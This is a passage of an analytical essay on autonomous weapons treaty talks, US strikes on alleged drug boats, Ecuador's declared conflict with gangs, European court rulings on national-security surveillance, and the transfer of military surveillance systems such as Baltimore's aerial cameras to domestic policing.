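A ban on developing these weapons would constrain the police even under a treaty about war, because companies and governments develop weapons before anyone knows exactly who will use them. If a company in a country that has joined the treaty wanted to build a robot that finds and shoots people, it could not sell the robot to the army, which is likely to be the largest customer, and police forces seldom have the money to pay for a new weapon on their own. The ban would apply even if the company said the robot was only for the police, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and a robot that can shoot people in a city can also do so in a war.

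A government that wanted the robot could make the weak argument that a treaty with the CCW's scope does not regulate what it develops for its police. States develop most weapons in peacetime, so a ban on development that applied only during armed conflict would be almost useless, and lawyers have good reason to reject an interpretation that makes a rule useless. A sentence in the treaty applying the ban to development at all times would remove the argument.

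The ICRC's wording has a larger gap, because it covers developing and using the weapons but not buying, storing or exporting them. The December draft dealt with those acts in a separate paragraph, which applied only to weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. A police force might therefore import the robot from a country outside the treaty. The same paragraph of the draft also let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair said he had taken this exception from the treaty on cluster munitions, and some observers at the January meeting called it a loophole.

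The ban would also do little against improvised weapons. A police unit could add a small charge and free face-matching software to a commercial drone in a week, with no manufacturer for a treaty to stop. A direct rule on police use would then matter, but the CCW has none. The ban also would not affect robots that an officer controls remotely, or software that only recommends a suspect to an officer.

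### What the November conference decided

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the September report. The month before, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to advance to negotiations on an instrument. Nine countries abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

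Fewer states supported a binding treaty, since "an instrument" can also be a set of guidelines. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW, about half of the total.

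The proposals differed mainly in speed. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

The states then argued over the wording of the mandate, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that openly favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, then a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia objected to those words too. By half past three,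 the states had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the two-year mandate a significant step forward, although the mandate leaves the legal force of the text undecided. Løvold calls the process non-committal and points out that it gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. They would have had a veto anyway, because states also adopt CCW protocols by consensus. The pro-treaty states lost the explicit aim of a protocol, which would have made a veto in 2028 more embarrassing.

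None of the wording that Løvold reports would have extended the talks to policing. The Friday text proposed to "specify" and "codify" the law of war, with further rules only where appropriate. The dispute was about how much to add to the rules for armed conflict.

### What Russia, the United States and Turkey want

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new limits. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Turkey takes a similar position. It accepts a text that records points of agreement but does not think such a text should require constant human control at every stage of a weapon's use.

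The United States favours voluntary norms over new prohibitions. Its military's rule, Directive 3000.09, makes no exception for domestic use. As Sari (2026) cites it, the directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and engages targets without further human action, not by where soldiers use it.

The directive applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force, which matters for crowd control. Its exemptions from senior review mostly cover defensive systems that engage objects such as incoming missiles, so an autonomous weapon aimed at people would normally need the review. The directive tells commanders to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, but it does not mention the separate, police-like rules on force that American troops follow at home. Reviewers could therefore approve a weapon for a battlefield without asking whether soldiers could lawfully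 use it at a protest.

Other laws do more to restrict the use of autonomous weapons inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law, though Congress has made exceptions, including one for insurrections. The Constitution limits the force that soldiers and police may use against people. But none of these laws requires a police department to test an autonomous weapon before buying it.

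### Other places to make a treaty

Before the failure in November, Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) had predicted that a forum that works by consensus would probably never agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already named two alternatives, the UN General Assembly and a separate treaty that willing states negotiate among themselves. Neither would be limited to the CCW's scope, so the drafters could cover war and policing in one text. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International want such a treaty because they think autonomous weapons violate human rights in both settings.

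The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority after Iran, North Korea and Syria had prevented consensus at a conference. It has also started to discuss what the CCW leaves out. According to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, talks in New York in 2025 were to take up human rights concerns and the use of autonomous weapons by non-state groups. The CCW already covers some of these groups, because its 2001 amendment binds armed groups in an internal conflict, but it does not cover criminals or lone attackers.

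The October vote is a poor guide to how many states would take part if the talks moved to New York, because the resolution asked for negotiations inside the CCW. Russia says that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the talks, partly because it grounds them in the law of war. China also wants to develop the rules in the CCW, by consensus. A vote for a treaty that also regulated how governments police their own cities would probably be closer.

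A separate treaty among willing states would be quicker, and its members could make it as strict as they liked. States took this route for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after the CCW had only restricted them. The usual objection is that the main military powers would stay out. This objection is serious in war, where a state may fear giving up a weapon that its enemy keeps, but much weaker in policing. If Austria forbids its police to use robots that shoot people, it is no more vulnerable to Russia than before. Each state that wants this rule can pass a law for its own police, without Russia's consent or even a treaty.

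A treaty would add an obligation that a later government could not quietly repeal, and it could stop members from exporting the weapons to police forces elsewhere. But some governments that accept limits on their armies may refuse limits on their police, as the assurances about law and order in the 2001 amendment suggest. The drafters could put the police rules in an optional protocol, so that those governments could still join the rest. The governments most likely to turn such weapons on their own people could then decline the protocol, though they would find fewer countries willing to sell them the weapons.

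## Who decides that an exception applies, and who can check

If a rule applies only in war or only in peace, someone has to decide whether the country is at war. The government running the campaign has the soldiers, the intelligence reports and the lawyers, so it classifies the situation first, and it can act without confirmation from any international body. Courts sometimes disagree, but usually long afterward. Judges classified the fighting in Macedonia seven years after it happened, and the fighting in Timbuktu after twelve.

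### Self-judging exceptions and reviewable ones

Trade law has the clearest example of a dispute over who decides. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state break its trade commitments by taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States has long read the words "it considers" as leaving the whole exception to the state's own judgment. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel heard Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. It held that a panel can decide, as a question of fact, whether there is an emergency, but that the state judges what is necessary to deal with it, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures bear a plausible relation to the emergency.

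Russia won that case because its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down in 2014. In 2022 another panel found that no emergency justified the American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions, and did not change its policy.

In principle, the classification of armed conflicts is reviewable in the same way, because the Tadić test depends on facts and Common Article 3 does not contain the words "it considers". But if nobody outside the government can hear the case or see the evidence, a reviewable exception works like a self-judging one. The AI Act's national security exclusion has the same weakness.

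### The American strikes on alleged drug boats

In the largest current case of a government classifying its own use of force, the United States is attacking boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a federal ruling on a related lawsuit, describes how the campaign began. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that his administration had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an order allowing lethal strikes on suspected vessels, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, signed the memo on the campaign's legality on 5 September, three days after that strike.

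On 4 September the president notified Congress of the first strike and described the cartels as terrorist organisations with "paramilitary capabilities". At the start of October the administration told Congress in a second notice that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and that the president had determined their smugglers to be "unlawful combatants". CNN reported that this notice relied heavily on the memo, which the administration had not yet given to lawmakers.

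By early December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). StoptheDrugWar.org, which campaigns against the strikes, puts the toll at 251 in *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026), including 23 people who survived a strike but were not rescued. There had been more than 70 strikes by late October, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026), and at least two more followed.

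The same government still treats drug smuggling as a crime. According to Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a report to Congress by the official watchdogs, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people from April to June 2026. In the same period the Coast Guard stopped 25 smuggling operations, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 suspects. Someone smuggling cocaine by boat could therefore be put on trial or killed in a strike. The military's Southern Command, which runs the strikes, says it cannot publicly describe how it chooses between the two.

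### The argument for an armed conflict

The memo is secret, so its reasoning is known only from officials and members of Congress who have described it. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), written for the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a human rights group that opposes the strikes, compiles their accounts. The administration's lawyers reportedly concluded that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) with 24 groups, whose names are also secret. According to the lawyers, the groups are trying to kill Americans and destabilise friendly governments, and they sell drugs to fund that fight. The administration has also called the trafficking an armed attack on the United States and the strikes self-defence.

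The lawyers then had to explain why the boats were lawful targets. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the drugs count as military targets because they earn money for the cartels' war. The United States has long claimed a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as the oil that financed the Islamic State, although many other states reject that view. Under this theory, the crew count as either enemy fighters or collateral damage.

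The claim has a stronger version than the one officials usually give in public. Some of the groups may be in an armed conflict, though with Colombia or Mexico. A state that helps another government fight such a group can become a party to that conflict even if its own fighting doesn't meet the intensity threshold. But this argument requires that the other government invited the help and that the help really supports its operations, and Colombia's president at the time, Gustavo Petro, called the strikes murder.

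Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, an analysis by specialists in the law of war, applies the tests of intensity and organisation to the cartels. It finds that only the United States has used military means. Smuggling is a crime and can do great harm, but it is not an attack under the law of war, so there have been no hostilities between the two sides whose intensity could be measured. Most of the groups are also not organised to conduct military operations. The analysis accepts that the Colombian guerrilla group ELN, the Sinaloa Cartel and the Jalisco cartel might be, but none of them is fighting the United States.

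The intensity objection is the more serious of the two. The government may have evidence that a cartel has commanders, training camps and armed units, which would answer the objection about organisation. But secret intelligence could not answer the objection about intensity, because years of clashes between the cartels and American forces would already be publicly known. One reply is to count the tens of thousands of Americans who die of overdoses each year as casualties, but that would turn any deadly illegal trade into a war. Cocaine, which most of the boats are suspected of carrying, is also not the main cause of those deaths.

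Even if the conflict were real, it would be hard to classify the crews as lawful targets. *Operation Southern Spear* compares them to a civilian who drives a truck of ammunition from a factory to a port. The truck is a military target, but the driver is a civilian because his work is too remote from any fighting, and attackers must count his death as civilian harm. Someone who carries cocaine to unknown buyers is even further from the fighting. The Pentagon itself treated the drivers of the Islamic State's oil trucks as civilians.

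The government's treatment of survivors also fits badly with its theory. American forces have rescued three people from struck boats and released them without charge, two to their home countries and one to Costa Rica. Armies normally detain captured enemy fighters, and police normally charge captured smugglers. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he had told briefers that they seemed to need less evidence to kill people than to hold them.

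### What the targeters need to know

When a classification depends on group membership, it is only as reliable as the evidence of that membership. The August 2025 order reportedly requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult men on a boat belong to, or are affiliated with, a listed group. The Obama administration required near certainty for many of its drone strikes. According to Sara Jacobs, a Democratic representative who attended a classified briefing, an affiliate can be up to three links away from an actual member. Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June 2026 that the military uses three criteria to select boats and that evidence of drugs on board is not one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the drugs are the target.

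The Coast Guard's record gives a rough idea of the strikes' error rate. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling had no contraband. If the strikes were no better informed, about 14 of the first 70 boats would have carried no drugs. The military may strike only in its strongest cases, so the true figure may be lower. The Coast Guard discovers its mistakes when it boards a boat, but a missile usually destroys the evidence that would reveal one.

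The administration paused the strikes in late June 2026 and then revised its targeting guidance to identify more reliably which vessels are linked to listed groups, according to StoptheDrugWar.org's summary of a later watchdog report. Strikes resumed in August, and the new guidance is also secret. Better identification could save fishermen's lives, but it would not address the objection that no armed conflict exists.

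### Who has been able to look

The military's own lawyers were the first in a position to object. According to press reports that Isacson and Walsh cite, Southern Command's senior lawyer thought the strikes were unlawful, but more senior officials overruled him. An executive order of February 2025 had already made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. Once the Office of Legal Counsel had signed the memo, a military lawyer who disagreed with it could not argue the point further inside the government.

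The memo seems to rest on the president's word. Latin Times, relaying reporting by the New York Times, says that its conclusion relies largely on Trump's own statements that a conflict exists. Just Security found that a separate opinion, on the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, also leaned on presidential determinations of both fact and law. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reported that the Justice Department published that opinion within days, with heavy redactions. If the boat memo works the same way, the president determined that there was a war, his lawyers accepted this as fact, and the military treated the lawyers' opinion as law.

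Congress could have stopped the strikes but did not. The Senate rejected a resolution to end them on 8 October 2025, and the House did so on 17 December, both almost entirely along party lines. A 1973 law, the War Powers Resolution, also requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. That period ran out in November 2025. The administration replied that the strikes are not hostilities, because drones and other stand-off weapons put no American in danger. It thus justifies the killings by claiming an armed conflict, while denying that there are hostilities that would require a vote. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the two terms are defined in different bodies of law. But the administration's reading of "hostilities" would exempt almost any remote campaign against people who cannot shoot back from the 60-day limit, and weapons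 that keep soldiers out of danger are becoming more common.

The inspectors general can see classified material, which makes them the best-placed reviewers outside the chain of command. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an evaluation of the strikes on its own initiative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026). The evaluation covers whether the military followed its six-phase targeting process but not whether there is an armed conflict, and a campaign could follow all six phases and still be unlawful. By the end of June 2026, the inspectors general had completed no reviews of the operation.

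The court fight so far has been over access to the memo. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Klasfeld (2026), in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*, reported that on 30 September 2026 Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, its claims about internal deliberations and lawyer-client confidentiality. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy". He also held that the memo might still be protected as confidential advice to the president, and ordered the government to show him privately how widely it had circulated.

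The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order. Its lawyers argued that circulating the memo inside the executive branch could never end the protection, and that showing a judge the details would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October he called each argument baseless and refused. His review is limited, because in this case he can decide whether the public may read the reasoning but not whether it is right.

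Relatives of two Trinidadian men, Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, are suing for wrongful death in a federal court in Boston. The men died in a strike in October 2025 while, their families say, they were travelling home from work in Venezuela. A judge who reached the merits would have to consider whether the law of war applied. The administration maintains that courts cannot review its determination that an armed conflict exists. If judges accept that, the determination will be final in American law, whether or not the situation meets the Tadić test for armed conflict.

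The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights heard complaints about the strikes in March 2026. An American official told the commission that it had no jurisdiction because the law of war governs the strikes. That argument assumes there is an armed conflict, which is what the complainants wanted examined. The commission has ruled on this kind of question before. In 1997 it decided how to classify the battle at La Tablada. However, it can't enforce its findings.

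Some allies have applied a different kind of pressure. Britain reportedly paused some intelligence sharing in the autumn of 2025, Canada said it did not want its intelligence used for the strikes, and the Dutch government refused to let the operation use facilities in Aruba and Curaçao. These governments decided for themselves how to classify the strikes and acted on that decision. They could make the strikes a little harder to carry out, but the United States has other intelligence sources and bases.

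### No documented role for AI

No public evidence shows that AI selected any of the boats. The military has named the official who ordered each strike. By mid-July 2026 it had attributed 30 strikes to Southern Command's commander, 19 to Trump and 14 to Hegseth. If software is involved, it is probably used for decision support.

*Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, a Substack article, reports that the Pentagon will not say whether it uses AI in the strikes. It points to marketing material in which Palantir, a data analytics company, lists Southern Command as a user of its Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from many sources, including software that detects objects in images, and has tools for managing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms that the combatant commands use it. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays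 a Wall Street Journal report that the military used a model from Anthropic in the operation against Maduro, through the company's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic later went to court against the Pentagon.

This shows that the command has the tools and that American forces have probably used AI in the region, but not that Maven flagged a boat. Such software is well suited to finding small vessels at sea, but for decades forces found them without AI, using patrol aircraft, radar and intercepted calls.

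If software does recommend boats, neither the federal rules on civilian AI nor those on autonomous weapons would cover it. The criteria matter more here than the software, because a program that accurately found everyone within three links of a cartel member would comply with the order and still pick out cousins, mechanics and passengers.

### Ecuador's declared war on gangs

Ecuador made a similar claim about gangs inside its borders, and a court had to review the government's measures within weeks. In January 2024 a gang leader known as Fito disappeared from a prison in Guayaquil, inmates took guards hostage, and gunmen stormed a television studio during a live broadcast. President Daniel Noboa declared a state of emergency on 8 January. The next day he issued Decree 111, which recognised an internal armed conflict, named 22 gangs as terrorist organisations and parties to the conflict,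 and ordered the armed forces to neutralise them under the law of war.

Ecuador's constitution requires the president to send every state of emergency declaration to the Constitutional Court, which reviews it even if nobody complains. The constitution lists armed conflict and serious internal unrest as separate grounds for a declaration. The court could therefore accept that the country faced a crisis without accepting that it was at war.

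In its first ruling, in February 2024, Ecuador's Constitutional Court upheld President Noboa's state of emergency because of the unrest, but held that whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts under international law, not on a president's declaration. In May it struck down a new emergency in five provinces because the government had not presented facts establishing an armed conflict. Noboa declared another within two weeks, covering seven provinces, and the court upheld it because of the unrest alone. The court took the same approach in later rulings.

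The gangs are more plausibly armed groups than most of the boats' crews. Some control neighbourhoods and prisons, carry military rifles and attack soldiers. But there were 22 of them, often fighting each other, and the government did not show how organised each one was or how intense the fighting between it and the state had been. The bilateral approach would have required the government to do so, though a court that added up the violence across the gangs might have been more receptive to its case.

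The rulings constrained the emergency decrees far more than they constrained the campaign. Soldiers stayed on the streets, and the government went on describing the situation as an armed conflict. In December 2024 an air force patrol in Guayaquil detained four boys aged between 11 and 15, whose burnt bodies turned up weeks later. A year after the detention, a court convicted 11 soldiers over the boys' forced disappearance, which suggests that the ordinary courts had not accepted the armed conflict label either. By then the government and the judges were in open conflict. In 2025 the Constitutional Court suspended parts of new security laws, including one that wrote the internal armed conflict into statute, and Noboa led a march against the court. In September the court annulled that law because of how the legislature had passed it.

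The United States has since joined in. The Lead Inspector General reports that in early 2026 a combined operation struck a training camp of the Comandos de la Frontera, a trafficking group. Isacson and Walsh cite a New York Times investigation of what appears to be the same operation, which found that the target was a dairy farm and that soldiers allegedly tortured people there. A constitutional court that reviews the legal ground for an emergency cannot catch that kind of error before a raid.

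### What the EU's highest court requires

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments have often argued that this puts their security measures beyond the reach of the EU Court of Justice. The court has rejected this argument when a government relied only on calling a measure a matter of national security.

The clearest statement that courts can review a state's use of a security exception came in Commission v. Poland and two joined cases (2020). Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had refused to take their share of asylum seekers under an EU scheme, citing their responsibility for law and order and internal security. The EU Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape an EU obligation merely by invoking those interests. The state must prove that it needs the exception, which in this case meant assessing the danger posed by each applicant. The scheme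 had expired in 2017, two and a half years before the judgment, so the ruling came too late to make the three governments take the people they had refused.

Privacy International (2020) applied similar reasoning to surveillance. British law had let ministers order telephone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Britain argued that these transfers were a matter of national security and therefore outside EU law. The judges held that EU law governs what companies do with their customers' data, even on a minister's orders, and forbids indiscriminate transfers of that data to the agencies.

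The judgment's reasoning greatly limits its reach. EU privacy law does not apply when an agency collects data itself, without ordering a company to help, so only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights remain. This line of cases would therefore not cover an intelligence service that buys its own cameras and runs its own face-matching software, but it would cover one that orders a mobile operator to hand over location data.

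La Quadrature du Net, decided on the same day, concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records on all their customers. The judges allowed such a general order only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or an independent body must be able to check, with binding effect, that the threat exists. Fighting crime, however serious, does not justify such an order. In a 2022 case from Ireland, the judges confirmed that even very serious crime is not a threat to national security, and that police may not use records kept for national security to investigate ordinary crime.

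Part of the French case dealt with software. French law let the intelligence services have companies run an algorithm over the traffic of all their users to look for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The judges permitted this under the same conditions, and added some about the program:

- The patterns it looks for must be specific and reliable, and the state must re-examine them regularly.
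- It must not rely on sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin or religion, in isolation.
- A person must check each match individually before the authorities take any measure against someone because of it.

These are among the few binding rules on how a national security algorithm must work. They come from privacy law and predate the AI Act. Requiring a human check would do less than it seems if analysts approved matches out of habit, and the judges did not say how much time or information the analyst must have.

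France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused the government's request to disregard the judgment as beyond the EU's powers. But in April 2021 it accepted that the terrorist threat justified keeping everyone's records, and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. The prime minister has since renewed the order every year, so a measure the EU judges allowed only temporarily has become almost permanent. France did strengthen its review by requiring the Conseil d'État to rule within 24 hours if the prime minister overrides the surveillance commission's objection, and the measure normally cannot begin until it does. Belgium's constitutional court annulled the country's data retention law, and parliament replaced it in 2022 with one that ties much of the retention to areas with high crime rates or sensitive sites. In Britain a tribunal declared the old power unlawful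 in 2021, but by then the country had left the EU and had a newer surveillance law.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The European Convention on Human Rights lists national security among the reasons that can justify interfering with private life, but has no general exclusion for it. A government that relies on national security must still show that the interference has a basis in law and is necessary. The European Court of Human Rights usually defers to governments on whether a threat exists. In A. and Others v. the United Kingdom (2009), it accepted that the danger from al-Qaeda amounted to a public emergency, even though no other European state had declared one. It still found that Britain's detention of foreign suspects without trial went too far. In Janowiec and Others v. Russia (2013), however, which concerned secret files on the 1940 massacre of Polish prisoners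 at Katyn, it held that national courts must be able to question a claim of national security that is arbitrary or has no reasonable basis in the facts.

In surveillance cases, the court has focused on who approves the surveillance and who checks it. Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021) was a challenge to the mass interception that Edward Snowden had exposed. The judges accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required approval at the start by a body independent of the government, supervision while the operation runs, and an independent review afterwards. Britain's system fell short because a minister approved the warrants and because applications did not have to state what kinds of search terms analysts would use. By then Britain had largely replaced that system with one in which a judicial commissioner must also approve warrants, and it later changed the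 law again to protect journalists' material.

Hungary shows how little a court ruling changes when a government does not want to comply. In Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the justice minister could authorise secret surveillance in anti-terrorism cases without an independent check. In 2021, journalists revealed that Hungarian reporters had been among the targets of Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone. The court found the same defect in Hungary's law again in 2022.

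In Glukhin v. Russia, the case of the metro protester, the court applied these principles to face recognition. The Russian government justified its measures as crime prevention, and the crime was failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration. The court held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that a law allowing it must set detailed limits and strong safeguards against abuse. Russian law let the authorities process biometric data in connection with any court proceedings. It did not limit the situations or purposes in which they could do so, or the people they could target.

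Russia did not comply with the ruling. Under a June 2022 law, it no longer carries out the court's judgments that became final after 15 March of that year. The ruling has more force in the 46 states that are still members of the Council of Europe, where a police force that uses live face recognition against peaceful protesters can expect to lose at the European Court of Human Rights. The outcome is less certain for an intelligence service, whose lawyers could argue that a terrorist threat meets the court's high standard for justifying the technology, even though a peaceful protest with a cardboard figure did not.

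## How AI systems pass between military and domestic use

When judges review a surveillance system, they know who uses it and for what purpose, but both can change after the ruling. An army can lend a drone to border guards, a company can sell the police a product it developed for a war, and a ministry can give an old programme a new label. Each change should bring in different rules, but the software may stay the same, and people outside the agencies involved may never hear about the change.

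### How a system changes hands

Suppose an EU country's army buys software that tracks every vehicle in a drone's video. The army wants the software for a war abroad, and its engineers test it on desert roads. The table shows what should happen as the software moves towards domestic use.

| Change | Rules that should then apply | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The army buys the software for the war | Law of war, with a weapons review if the software is part of a weapon | Army lawyers and testers |
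| The army lends the drone and its crew to border guards | AI Act rules for border control; the right to privacy | Staff of the two agencies, who both want the loan |
| The maker sells the software to a city police force | AI Act rules for police; data protection law | Officials who approve the budget, rival bidders, journalists |
| The police bought it to solve murders but start using it to catch shoplifters | An updated assessment of the effect on people's rights | Auditors who read the search logs |
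| The interior ministry takes over the system and calls the work national security | Human rights law; national surveillance law | The body that supervises the intelligence service, if there is one |

Outsiders are most likely to notice an AI system moving between military and domestic use when the move involves a purchase, because a purchase leaves a contract and often needs a vote. If only the system's purpose changes, the search logs may be the only record.

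The rules are looser in the United States, where the civilian memorandum M-25-21 should normally cover a loan to a federal border agency but not a sale to a city police force. Local police can also buy equipment through federal supply channels under the 1122 programme, and these purchases can go unmonitored. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency's *The 1122 Program* (2024) quotes a 2014 White House review, which explained that the programme makes no grants or transfers and so "there is no compliance to monitor".

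Agencies can easily skip retesting because the software already works. But a program that follows lorries on empty roads may mistake one taxi for another in a city, and police who rely on it may stop the wrong driver.

### From Iraq to Baltimore

One well-documented transfer began with Angel Fire, an aircraft-mounted camera system that watched a wide area continuously. The US Air Force's research laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory developed it, and the Marine Corps sponsored its use in Iraq, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset*. To find out who was planting roadside bombs, analysts could start from an explosion and trace people's movements backwards through stored footage of a whole town. Ross McNutt, who led the design team, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which sold the technology for civilian use.

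In January 2016 the company began flying small planes over Baltimore for the city's police. Digital Trends reported that the planes could watch about a third of the city at once, for up to ten hours a day, and that a couple from Texas had paid for the flights through a local foundation. The public learned about the flights only in August, from news reports, and the police ended the programme after an outcry. The people of Baltimore, unlike the Iraqis the cameras had watched, had the protection of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but no judge had considered what it required before the flights began.

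The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes how the police tried again more openly. They announced a six-month trial in December 2019, held public meetings, and won a city board's approval for the contract on 1 April 2020. A private foundation, Arnold Ventures, was to pay the initial cost of about $3.7 million. The planes photographed around 90 per cent of the city once a second for an estimated 12 hours a day, weather permitting. The contract, rather than the cameras, limited the images to one pixel per person.

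Between 15 and 25 contractors analysed the pictures. When police asked about a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the analysts traced people and cars from the scene to where they had come from and where they went. They could also trace anyone those people had met. The contract allowed them to combine the tracks with data from street cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, which could help to identify a person shown as a pixel in the pictures.

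The contract and the police's assurances offered less protection than they seemed to. The police told the city and the courts that they would keep unanalysed pictures for 45 days. An audit by the Policing Project at New York University found that they had kept everything for the first three months. After that they kept most of it, because a single request about a given day preserved all of that day's pictures. Officers could then reuse the pictures in other cases.

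Local activists sued in April 2020. They lost before a trial judge and a three-judge appeal panel, but in June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit ruled for them by eight votes to seven. The majority held that the pictures let police reconstruct the whole of a person's movements, so looking at them was a search that required a warrant. The dissenters stressed Baltimore's murder rate and the residents who wanted the planes. Their argument is serious, because the programme had helped in about 200 investigations, but it supports letting police search the pictures after a judge approves, which the ruling allows.

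The flights had stopped before the judgment, when the pilot programme ended on 31 October 2020. A new mayor opposed the programme, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. By then the police had deleted about 86 per cent of the pictures, and the ruling concerned their access to the rest. When the judges asked whether the flights could restart, the city's lawyer answered, "Not under this Mayor." The ruling was preliminary, and it binds only federal courts in Maryland and four nearby states.

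People did most of the tracking in Baltimore, so the number of analysts limited how many residents the police could follow. Software that tracked every pixel automatically would remove that limit, and the judges' reasoning would apply to it more strongly, because they considered what the pictures could reveal. The case shows that a military system can enter policing before anyone checks it against domestic law. Courts can apply that law later, but in Baltimore this took five years, investigative reporters, an audit and plaintiffs willing to appeal twice.

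### What happened when police got military equipment

A single case is not enough to establish the usual effects of such transfers. Researchers have more evidence on transfers of weapons and vehicles, because the Pentagon has given local police surplus equipment since the 1990s under what is now called the 1033 programme. The items range from rifles and armoured vehicles to office supplies.

In 2017 two economics papers found that military equipment given to police reduced crime. The Justice Department cited them that year, when the Trump administration lifted limits that President Obama had imposed after the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Both papers relied on data that journalists had obtained in 2014, which recorded equipment by county, although individual police forces receive it. If a suburban force gets an armoured truck while crime falls in the city next door, the county data will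 make it look as if the truck reduced crime.

Gunderson and colleagues (2020), in *Counterevidence of crime reduction effects from federal grants*, first reproduced the earlier results with the same data. They then used newer records for individual forces and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. According to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), the two sets of records also contradicted each other, with each listing deliveries to counties that the other did not.

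Lowande (2020), in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, studied what happened when police forces lost military equipment. In 2015 the Obama administration recalled some types of equipment from several hundred forces. Other forces escaped the recall for reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime, so he could compare similar forces that did and did not lose equipment. He found essentially no difference in violent crime or officers' safety. He also examined 3.8 million inventory records. In a typical quarter, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from police inventories, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). Earlier studies had treated a list of what forces held at one moment as a record of what they had held for years.

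Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, considered the equipment data incomplete and instead studied SWAT teams, police units modelled on military special forces. He compared each of about 9,000 American police agencies with itself across 2000, 2004 and 2008. In one model, violent crime rose by 6.5 per cent after an agency acquired a SWAT team. When he allowed each agency its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. He found no evidence in either model that the teams reduced crime or protected officers.

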